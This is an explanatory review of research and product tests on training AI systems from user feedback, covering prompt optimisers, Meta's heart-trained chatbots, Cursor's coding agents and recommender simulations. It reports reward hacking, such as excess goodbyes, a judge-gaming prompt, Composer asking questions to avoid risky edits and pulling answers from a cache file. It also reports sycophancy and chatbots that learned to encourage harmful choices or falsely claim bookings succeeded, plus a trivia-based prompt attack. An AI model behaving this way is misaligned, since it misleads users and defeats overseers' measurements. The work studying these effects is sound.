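| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA learned from fewer attempts because written feedback contains more information than a score. A compiler error, for example, shows where a program failed, while a score of zero shows only that it did. A message such as "that's twice as long as I asked for" could also show what went wrong, but these experiments used test scores and automatic feedback, not customers' reactions. *PrefPO* (2026) revises prompts using pairwise preferences and averaged 0.875 on nine tasks, compared with 0.870 for GEPA.

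Some of the gains come from fitting answers more closely to the test's requirements. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut its average output from 1,104 to 727 tokens. The new prompt instructed the model to write only the final answer after its reasoning, in a specified format, so answers that had nearly matched the reference now matched it exactly. The model didn't necessarily get better at mathematics, but the change would still help a user who wants short answers in a particular format.

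An optimised prompt can be reused on another model, unlike trained weights. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues developed on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But the benefit doesn't always carry over. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) compared GEPA with a simpler optimiser on PUPA, using prompts that both methods had developed on GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA's prompt scored higher on that model, but on Qwen3.5-9B it scored 90.5%, compared with 95.9% for the simpler optimiser's prompt.

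Prompt improvement and weight training can also be combined. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternated between improving prompts with GEPA and training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. On a hard version of HoVer, the improved prompts alone gave 10.6% accuracy, the trained weights alone 11.6%, and the two together 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all the gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. The weights were trained alongside the evolving prompts, so these figures don't show what reinforcement learning would achieve by itself.

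The combination also left the model better able to learn new tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a second round of training on HoVer made almost no progress, and accuracy fell to about zero. A model that had learned mathematics by the combined method did nearly as well in the second round as one with no earlier training. This matters for a product that keeps learning from its users, because they will keep bringing new kinds of tasks.

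### Finding and undoing a bad lesson

A prompt is easier to inspect than billions of weights. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this helps when the feedback itself is harmful. They simulated users with delusional ideas. Users who trusted AI rewarded the model for agreeing with them, while users who were sceptical of AI rewarded reasonable answers. Both the prompt optimiser GEPA and reinforcement learning taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to flatter the trusting users.

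After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely revealed why it treated the two groups differently, whereas GEPA's prompts described the strategy openly. Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the instructions for that strategy, which reduced the flattery and improved the answers by the standard they cared about. Reinforcement learning also needed about 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA across the three settings they studied.

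The researchers chose settings where the bad strategy was simple enough to need no written reasoning, which favours prompts in this comparison. In most runs they also asked GEPA to look for loopholes, and they told the model that cleaned up the prompt what to remove. A company that doesn't know what its users are rewarding would have a harder job.

Readable text can still have unexpected effects. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions that make a model fail. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

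Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a live system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. A company can restore an earlier prompt quickly, but it first has to notice the problem. Wahi warns that a bad instruction in a shared prompt affects a whole class of later answers.

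### Choosing what one can't describe

Visual taste is much harder to describe than length, and people can often choose the picture they prefer without being able to say why. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,000 AI-generated images from around 200 people, with about 15 people rating each image on a sliding scale. They trained a model to predict a person's rating from the image, the prompt, and the person's background and earlier ratings.

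The hardest test used pairs of images on which people disagreed, so a model that predicts the same taste for everyone can only match chance. The personal model picked the image the person preferred 61% of the time for people in its training data and 55% for new people. Some of the difficulty comes from pairs that a person rated almost equally, and accuracy on ordinary pairs rose to nearly 80% when the team left these out.

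To use these predictions, the team had a language model write 20 variations of a prompt and an image generator produce a picture from each. The prediction model chose the best picture for a particular person, and the process repeated up to five times. This led to darker lighting for one person and a downward camera angle for another, though neither had asked for the change. Once a system has learned such a preference from ratings, it can add it to the prompt without changing the image generator's weights.

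Six people then compared the pictures without knowing how they had been made. The table gives the resulting Elo scores.

| Picture | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Tuned to another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| Tuned with HPSv3, a general model of human preferences | 959 |
| Tuned with Q-Align, a general model of image quality | 922 |

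People would choose the picture tuned for them over the original about 57% of the time, and over one tuned for somebody else about 54% of the time. Of the 49-point gain over the original, 22 points also appeared in pictures tuned for other people, so nearly half of the benefit wasn't personal. The exact split is uncertain because there were only six viewers. The two general models made the pictures worse, partly by making them look oversaturated.

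*POET* (2025) describes an image tool whose users mark the pictures they like most and least. GPT-4o then looks for patterns, such as composition or tone, that they seem to prefer or avoid. The tool uses these patterns, along with a stored profile of the user's past requests and satisfaction ratings, to adapt how it expands later prompts. Maerten and colleagues describe another system, ViPer, in which users comment once on a set of reference images and a language model extracts their tastes from the comments. ViPer requires more effort from users because they have to put their reactions into words.

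Learning from choices takes time, and a new user hasn't made any yet. Maerten and colleagues' model starts with a new user's ratings of 15 images, finds the five earlier users with the most similar taste, and combines what it learned about them. This method produced the 55% accuracy for new users, so the model's limited ability to predict their taste depended on data from other users.

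## Randomised tests in live products

The experiments in the last two sections relied mostly on AI judges, simulated users or a handful of volunteers. A company with a live product can instead run an A/B test on its users. Most of the published tests come from Meta and Cursor. These tests measure whether people leave a heart, send more messages, click or accept a suggestion. The companies rarely tested whether people got better advice or finished their work sooner.

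### Chai's early experiment

Chai runs an app in which people talk to AI characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way of using users' behaviour that Chai tested in 2023. Chai left the chatbot's weights unchanged. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, normally four, and a small reward model picked the one to show.

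The team compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would keep the reply instead of asking for another, and the third whether both would happen. A separate group of new users got the chatbot with each reward model, and another group got it without one. The table shows the gains over that last group after 30 days.

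| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice the margin of error for the difference. A company choosing among the three models by conversation length alone would have made the wrong choice, even by its own commercial standard.

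Two side experiments help in judging later studies. In the first, the team trained reward models on datasets of 62,000 to 24 million replies, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length. A rival with a tenth of Chai's data would have had a smaller but still substantial gain. In the second, the team deliberately slowed the chatbot down, and one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

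### Training on hearts

Meta used heart reactions from users to update the weights of the model behind its assistant, Meta AI. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to people coming back. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with second-week use, although only about 0.1% of messages get one.

They trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a user would leave a heart on a chatbot's answer. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the answer and a label for whether it got a heart. Only about 1,000 examples would have had hearts at the natural rate, so they raised the share to 10%. This makes the predicted probabilities too high but needn't change how the classifier ranks answers. On later conversations, it ranked a random answer with a heart above a random answer without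 one 85% of the time.

Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the topic, since hearts are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI. Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on single labels learns to rank two answers to the same prompt. On a public dataset of paired answers, it was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on the pairs. But they created the single labels by randomly dropping one answer from each pair, so the prompt didn't help predict the label. The prompt is a strong predictor of hearts, so training on them could reduce accuracy by more.

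A comparison with past A/B tests is more convincing. The team took ten versions of Meta's chat model, none of them trained to receive more hearts, and had the classifier score their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often live users gave hearts. Ten versions is a small sample, but the true correlation is probably still above 0.8. Meta can therefore use the classifier to spot, before release, a version that would receive fewer hearts. However, the correlation could weaken once a model is trained to raise the score, because of the over-optimisation described earlier.

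Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70B Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts in training. All three also learned from a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both based on paid annotators' judgements. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and the training used the one with the highest reward.

| | Hearts ignored | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
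|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 prompts | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in heart rate, with 95% interval | – | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) |
| Classifier's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

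Training on users' reactions clearly changed how users reacted, at least in the version with the higher weight. The size of the change was also close to what the classifier predicted. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the intervals for the live results. But the gain was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 prompts, while the training changed the chatbot's manner for everyone. Most people never leave a heart, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether they liked the new manner.

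The paper reports the loss of helpfulness as about 4% and 16%, but only the differences between such scores are meaningful. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer to the most heart-trained version's about 56% of the time. For the milder version, the figure is about 52%. The loss per answer is modest, but it affects many more answers than receive hearts. The scores also come from the same reward model used to train all three versions, so they may not reflect faults that people would notice.

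The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Heart rates rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions were about half as likely as the original to end an answer with a question.

They also said goodbye too much. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one example, the milder version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. The version with the higher weight said goodbye turn after turn to a user who typed gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their summary lists no visible hacking for the milder version, although its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled.

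The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" get twice as many hearts as others, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by about 2%, far less than the 28% increase. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone. Removing the farewells would therefore fix the most embarrassing symptom but leave most of what the training had changed. Whether the warmer tone is also reward hacking depends on whether people are better off with it. The classifier can't be used to determine that, because it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

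Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, but their published A/B results cover only hearts. A chatbot that keeps ending conversations could lose users while getting more hearts from those who stay.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Another Meta team measured engagement directly, over a much longer series of tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and the following spring.

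For each new version, the team samples recent conversations, filters out private or unsafe material, drops near-duplicates and limits each character to 3% of the sample. Paid annotators then compare pairs of answers and choose the more engaging one, and the team trains a reward model on their choices. The team uses the reward model to select good answers for the new version to imitate, and then as the target for reinforcement learning. Finally, the team runs a seven-day A/B test of the new version against the old one, usually with 10% of traffic each.

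Engagement breadth is the average share of days in a week that a person uses the characters. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who use them at all. Depth can mislead because the new version may change who counts as a user. Suppose 100 people each send 50 messages a week, and a better version attracts another 20 who send five each. Average depth falls from 50 to 42.5, although nobody is using the product less.

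The table shows the results after launch, with approximate 95% margins. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's answer above the old version's. One set of prompts came from the public and the other from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
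| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper reports that all the versions except version 12 raised engagement, seven of the eight. This is true of depth, but version 8's breadth fell slightly, and neither of its results is distinguishable from chance. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly improved both depth and breadth, so their gains in depth are unlikely to come from casual users leaving.

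Some of these gains came from new image features rather than from learning from conversations. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, as much as version 9's whole gain. Version 10 let the model add pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its improvement. Each test lasted only a week, and some of the early interest in a new version may come from novelty. If every gain had persisted, the eight results together would have raised breadth by about 21%. Meta could test whether the gains last by keeping a random group on an old version for several months.

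Engagement training made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Version 14 scored 58.7% on a mathematics benchmark and 55.8% on a programming one, while the Llama model that the team used for comparison scored 68.0% and 86.0%. This may not matter to people chatting with an invented character. The share of test answers that broke the instructions of a character's creator fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, after annotators had marked violations and rewritten some of the answers.

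### Why version 12 failed

On the public's prompts, the reward model gave version 12 a win rate of 70.7% over its predecessor, the largest improvement of any version, but live users wrote less. On internal prompts, the same kind of reward model gave it a win rate of only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could no longer score reliably.

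The team responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and produced two of the best results, and version 14 came after the team had adopted the rule. Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates. The gap was 11 points for version 14 and less than six for every other version. A large gap may therefore be the better warning sign, but a single failure can't establish either rule, and the drop in depth was only slightly larger than its margin of error.

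The reward model had learned mainly from paid annotators, so careful human judgement didn't prevent over-optimisation.

### Fresh conversations

The most useful experiment for the feedback-loop argument tested the effect of the data's age. The team trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

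This comparison isolates the value of recent conversations well, because the copies started from the same point. The new data was the conversations themselves, not users' ratings of them, and the reward still came mainly from the model of annotators' choices. Usage data can evidently help a company by showing which situations its model needs to handle, even if the company ignores users' ratings.

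Reward models also become outdated quickly. One trained on annotations up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would give 50%. Its successor, trained with October's data added, reached 72.1%. On conversations that annotators held themselves, the September model did no better than chance on later batches. Each new version gives different answers, and the old comparisons are of little use for judging them.

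Both results favour a company with steady, though not necessarily enormous, traffic. Meta says it can't use all of its daily conversations and trains on a selected sample. A smaller rival would need enough recent conversations to fill such a sample and enough users to detect a gain of one or two per cent in an A/B test.

Continuing to update a model can also help when the rewards are based on clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, a version updated daily with click-based rewards had a higher click rate than one without the daily updates. In a thirty-day test, replacing Taobao's earlier system with AIGQ raised orders by 10.3%, but that increase reflects the whole new design, not just the feedback.

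### Annotators or users

Nie and colleagues had plenty of user reactions and built models to predict whether a person would continue within ten minutes, leave a heart or a thumbs-up, leave a thumbs-down, or write a comment. They used only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up, and only as extra help in choosing which answers the next version should imitate. They judged user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

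People tend to give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-up favours long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, amid thanks and good wishes, so training on them can teach a model the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions from the activity rather than the quality of the answer. A reaction may also reflect how the user felt about earlier turns.

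The hearts experiment shows several of these problems in practice. Its chatbot asked fewer questions, said more goodbyes and gained most in companionship. So the two Meta teams largely agree about how user signals affect a model, but disagree about whether giving those signals a small weight makes the damage acceptable. They also measured success differently. Han and colleagues trained on hearts and then counted hearts, so any trick that won hearts would count as success. Nie and colleagues trained on annotators' choices but counted days and messages, so a model that exploited flaws in the reward model could still do badly with users, as version 12 did.

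Neither team trained a chatbot mainly on users' reactions. In the hearts experiment, rewards based on annotators had a combined weight of 1.0, while hearts had a weight of at most 0.3. Neither team published an A/B test that compared rewards from annotators with rewards from users, with everything else equal.

Annotators are noisy judges of engagement as well. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers. Training on their judgements raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. When measured against labels from one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy stayed close to 59%. The main advantage of annotators is control, since a company can give them clearer instructions or balance the length of the answers they compare, which it can't do with the public.

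Even perfect rewards would not prevent every unwanted behaviour. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. The conversations it trained on already contained emojis, and the model imitated the style of its own earlier turns. The team now cleans up the conversations before training on them.

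### Clicks on adverts

Meta has also had a good result from training a language model directly on the public's behaviour. Its advertising system offers businesses several rewritten versions of an advert's text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, the model that writes these versions, on data showing which texts people had clicked.

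Businesses had long run the same advert with different wordings, so Meta had records in which the picture and target audience were identical and only the text varied. The team turned these into pairs, marked the text with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a reward model in the usual way. A reward model trained to predict each text's click rate separately was worse at ranking similar texts. Pairing removes much of the problem the chatbot teams had, because both texts have the same topic and setting. Each click rate is also based on thousands of viewers, while a chatbot answer usually has one reader.

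In a ten-week test, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good adverts. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the effect is probably real but could be small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts. Since Meta's system shows the versions that perform best, some of the extra clicks may come from having more texts to choose from rather than better writing.

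The team trained on clicks because purchases, its preferred measure, were too rare. Clicks are still close to what advertisers want, so for the advertiser they are better evidence of benefit than a heart on a chatbot's answer, but they do not show that the people who clicked benefited. The training used one fixed set of old records, most of them from human-written adverts, so the experiment shows that feedback data is valuable but does not test a continuing feedback loop.

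### Cursor's code suggestions

Programmers who accept a suggestion from Cursor Tab have more at stake than people who tap a heart icon, because the code goes into their work. SpaceX, which owns Cursor, has since renamed it Grok Build, as Bonifacic reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

In Cursor's example reward for Tab, described earlier, the values 0.75 and −0.25 make a suggestion worth showing only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold c. If an acceptance earns 1 − c and a rejection earns −c, the average reward for showing a suggestion is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c, which is positive only when p is above c. The policy can learn when to show nothing from these rewards alone, without having to output a probability.

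The older approach left the suggesting model unchanged and added a filter. Jackson and colleagues describe one that GitHub Copilot used in 2022, a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. If the score was a probability of acceptance, as Cursor guesses, the equivalent rewards would be 0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one. Cursor trained the suggesting model itself because that model already represented the code much better than a filter with 11 inputs could.

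Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Filtering out only suggestions that users would have rejected would have had almost the same effect. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, removing 21 of the rejected ones would leave 30 acceptances out of 79, a rate of 38%, which is 27% higher than before. The published figures therefore don't show that Tab learned to write better suggestions. Fewer interruptions are still an improvement, and in this example unwanted suggestions fall from 70 to 49.

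Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they assigned programmers to the two models at random. If Cursor compared periods before and after the release, changes in its users or its editor could explain some of the difference.

### Cursor's coding agent

Composer, Cursor's agent, carries out whole tasks. Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments, which simulate computers realistically but people much less realistically. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give this as the reason for learning from live sessions. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens of interactions. Short cycles matter because the signal is noisy and older data would make over-optimisation more likely.

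Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error for the A/B test of Composer described earlier, so readers can't tell how reliable its gains of 2% to 3% are. The new version was also faster, and Chai's experiment with artificial delays suggests that speed alone can change user behaviour by a few per cent, although a companion app is a very different product.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was the broken tool commands described earlier, and the other was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a risky edit could lose points but a question could not. Suppose a surviving edit earns 1 and a rejected one loses 1. An edit with a 30% chance of surviving then has an average reward of −0.4, while a question earns 0. Composer learned to ask questions when a task looked hard, and its editing rate began to fall sharply. Cursor's engineers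 noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

A reward of 0 for doing nothing works as intended for Tab, because doing nothing is often the right choice. Under the same scoring, an agent with a job to do can score better by avoiding the work. Asking a question is sometimes right too, so Cursor couldn't simply penalise all questions. The hearts experiment had the opposite bias and reduced the number of questions. Whether feedback training makes a model ask too much or too little therefore depends on how the company scores a turn without a finished answer.

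Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but harder to get away with, because real people trying to get things done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet because users don't expose hacks they enjoy. Programmers notice when an agent won't write code, and the product records it, but Meta's users gave more hearts to a chatbot that flattered them and said goodbye too often.

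Live feedback also appears to supplement Composer's training rather than provide most of its skill. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5 on a large amount of additional code, then on simulated tasks. This second stage rewards correct, concise and well-made code, with extra rewards for style and communication. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the next version's improvement to harder training, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and to short written hints at the point where the model went wrong. It doesn't mention learning from live users.

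Simulated training also produced hacks. Composer 2.5 was once asked to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and it recovered the missing details from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it needed. So training on simulated tasks instead of users' reactions doesn't eliminate hacks, although a company can inspect and repair a simulated task more easily than it can change what users reward.

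Cursor's measures are better evidence of benefit than hearts are, because code that stays in a project has usually passed some inspection. But a programmer may keep mediocre code because replacing it would take too long. Nobody in these tests measured how long the work took.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects. The developers estimated that using Cursor had made them 20% more productive, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The 39-point gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is the more lasting result, because acceptances and satisfied replies depend on what users believe at the time.

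## Simulations of the feedback loop

The live tests lasted days or weeks, and the companies could see what users did but not what would have served them best. In a simulation, researchers write the users' preferences into the program. They can run the feedback loop for many rounds, compare the outcome with those preferences, and repeat the run with a different algorithm. But the results depend on assumptions about users, some of which are guesses.

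### How a small lead grows

Suppose an app ranks two equally good videos, A and B, by total clicks. A has 11 clicks and B has 10, so A goes first. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) weights the item in position n by n^−0.8, which roughly matches how clicks fall off in real ranked lists. By this rule, the second position gets 2^−0.8 = 0.57 times as many clicks as the first. If 10% of visitors click A, 5.7% click B.

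| Visitors so far | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 67 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 1,011 | 584 | 427 |

These are averages. Chance could put B ahead early on, and B would then pull further ahead instead. More clicks don't correct the mistake, because the ranking influences every new click. In a list of a hundred equally good videos, the last would get about a fortieth as many clicks as the first.

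Correcting for position, as described earlier, would solve the problem. Showing the two videos in random order would also solve it. Each would then get about 79 clicks per 1,000 visitors, and A would stay one click ahead on average.

### Users with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each chose one new item per round. How much a user enjoyed an item depended on how well its attributes matched the user's tastes, which never changed. For the first ten rounds, users saw new items in random order. The researchers then trained a recommender on everyone's choices and retrained it in each of the next 90 rounds. They tested four common kinds of recommender, plus one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had data on how much each user would enjoy each item.

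The team measured how similar two users' choices had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and have four in common, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices even under ideal recommendations, so the team measured how far the overlap exceeded that level.

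A recommender trained only once made similar users' choices slightly too alike, but the effect faded. When retrained every round, all four real recommenders made users' choices overlap more than the ideal one did, and this excess overlap kept growing without making users better off. Ranking by popularity had the strongest effect across the whole population. Users who lost the most compared with ideal recommendations also tended to have the most excess overlap. This correlation fits the idea that the feedback loop works badly for people with unusual tastes, but doesn't establish it.

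The lack of benefit is less surprising given the assumption that users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender could teach them very little and mostly influenced them through its ranking. On a real video site, people know much less about what they haven't seen, so recommendations have more room to help. The growing similarity is a more reliable result, since it also appeared when the team changed how strongly an item's position in the ranking affected choices. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence increased users' enjoyment and reduced the similarity.

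In later work, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon shopping data to simulate recommenders that retrain periodically on new purchases (*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*). In these simulations, the feedback loop made individual customers' purchases more varied but made purchases across all customers less varied, concentrating demand on a few popular products. For example, suppose one customer buys only obscure gardening books and another buys only obscure cookbooks. If a recommender leads both to buy the bestselling gardening book, cookbook and thriller instead, each buys a wider variety of books, but the shop sells fewer different titles.

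With some of the recommenders, customers' purchases also became more alike over time, so the choice of algorithm matters. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews such simulations and points out that the choice of model matters too. It adds that even large experiments on real people have reached opposite conclusions.

### Users whose tastes change

If recommendations change what people like, a platform can't simply compare its choices with a fixed set of preferences. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this case at DeepMind. In their simulation, a user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability σ(μ), the logistic function used earlier for comparisons. After a click, the interest rises by a small step δ, and after a showing without a click it falls by δ. The average change per showing is therefore

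δ · (2σ(μ) − 1)

With μ = 0.5, the user clicks 62% of the time, so the interest grows by about 0.24δ per showing on average. With μ = −0.5, it shrinks by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both get stronger when δ is positive. For about half of the items, δ is negative, so clicking makes the user lose interest. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if the user's interests eventually drift arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens if the system keeps showing the same item forever.

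A recommender can still affect how fast a user's interests drift. In simulations, five recommenders each chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Interests drifted fastest with a recommender that had information about how strongly interest in each item reinforced itself, and second fastest with one that had exact information about the user's current interests. Drift was slower with two standard methods that learn from clicks while exploring, and slowest with random recommendations. All except the random recommender soon narrowed the user's strongest interests to about five items.

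The fastest recommender also earned the most clicks in the long run, so a company that judged it by engagement would see only success. The model has no measure of welfare, so it cannot be used to determine whether the user is worse off, and someone may be glad to have developed a passion for gardening.

Exploration had mixed effects. Adding a little random noise to the recommender that was given the user's interests sped up the drift, because the noise led to items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Steadily adding new items worked better. When the pool grew from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 steps, the drift stopped under random recommendations and almost stopped under the method that always tried unseen items first. The other exploration method needed five new items at every step. The two recommenders with perfect information kept narrowing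 the user's interests however fast the pool grew.

A platform may therefore need to limit how often it shows the same kind of item, as well as try out new ones. But nobody can observe a real user's δ, and these rates come from a model in which items don't affect one another. In practice, watching ten bicycle repair videos may well make a person less interested in an eleventh.

More recent simulations use language models to play the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) gives each simulated user a personality, a memory and the ability to reflect on past recommendations, then compares traditional recommenders with ones that generate item codes, as Kuaishou's OneRec does. Language models can simulate richer behaviour than a formula can, but they may not behave like people.

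### A chatbot that learns to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models as simulated users to study training on thumbs-up feedback. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most settings, the same model also simulated the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10.

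In each round, the team collected conversations with the current version of the chatbot. It treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both with KTO. The conversations came from about 128,000 different openings in four settings.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
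| Booking a trip, table or ticket | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks and encourage the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The original chatbot rarely behaved this way, although it did in some of the advice conversations and agreed too readily about politics. Harmful answers became common after only a few rounds of training. Each round reinforced whichever ordinary variations in the chatbot's answers users rated highly, and these small changes added up to harmful answers without any deliberate search for them.

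At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The team then repeated the first setting with a mix of users, some of whom rewarded encouragement while the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful answers while treating the others normally.

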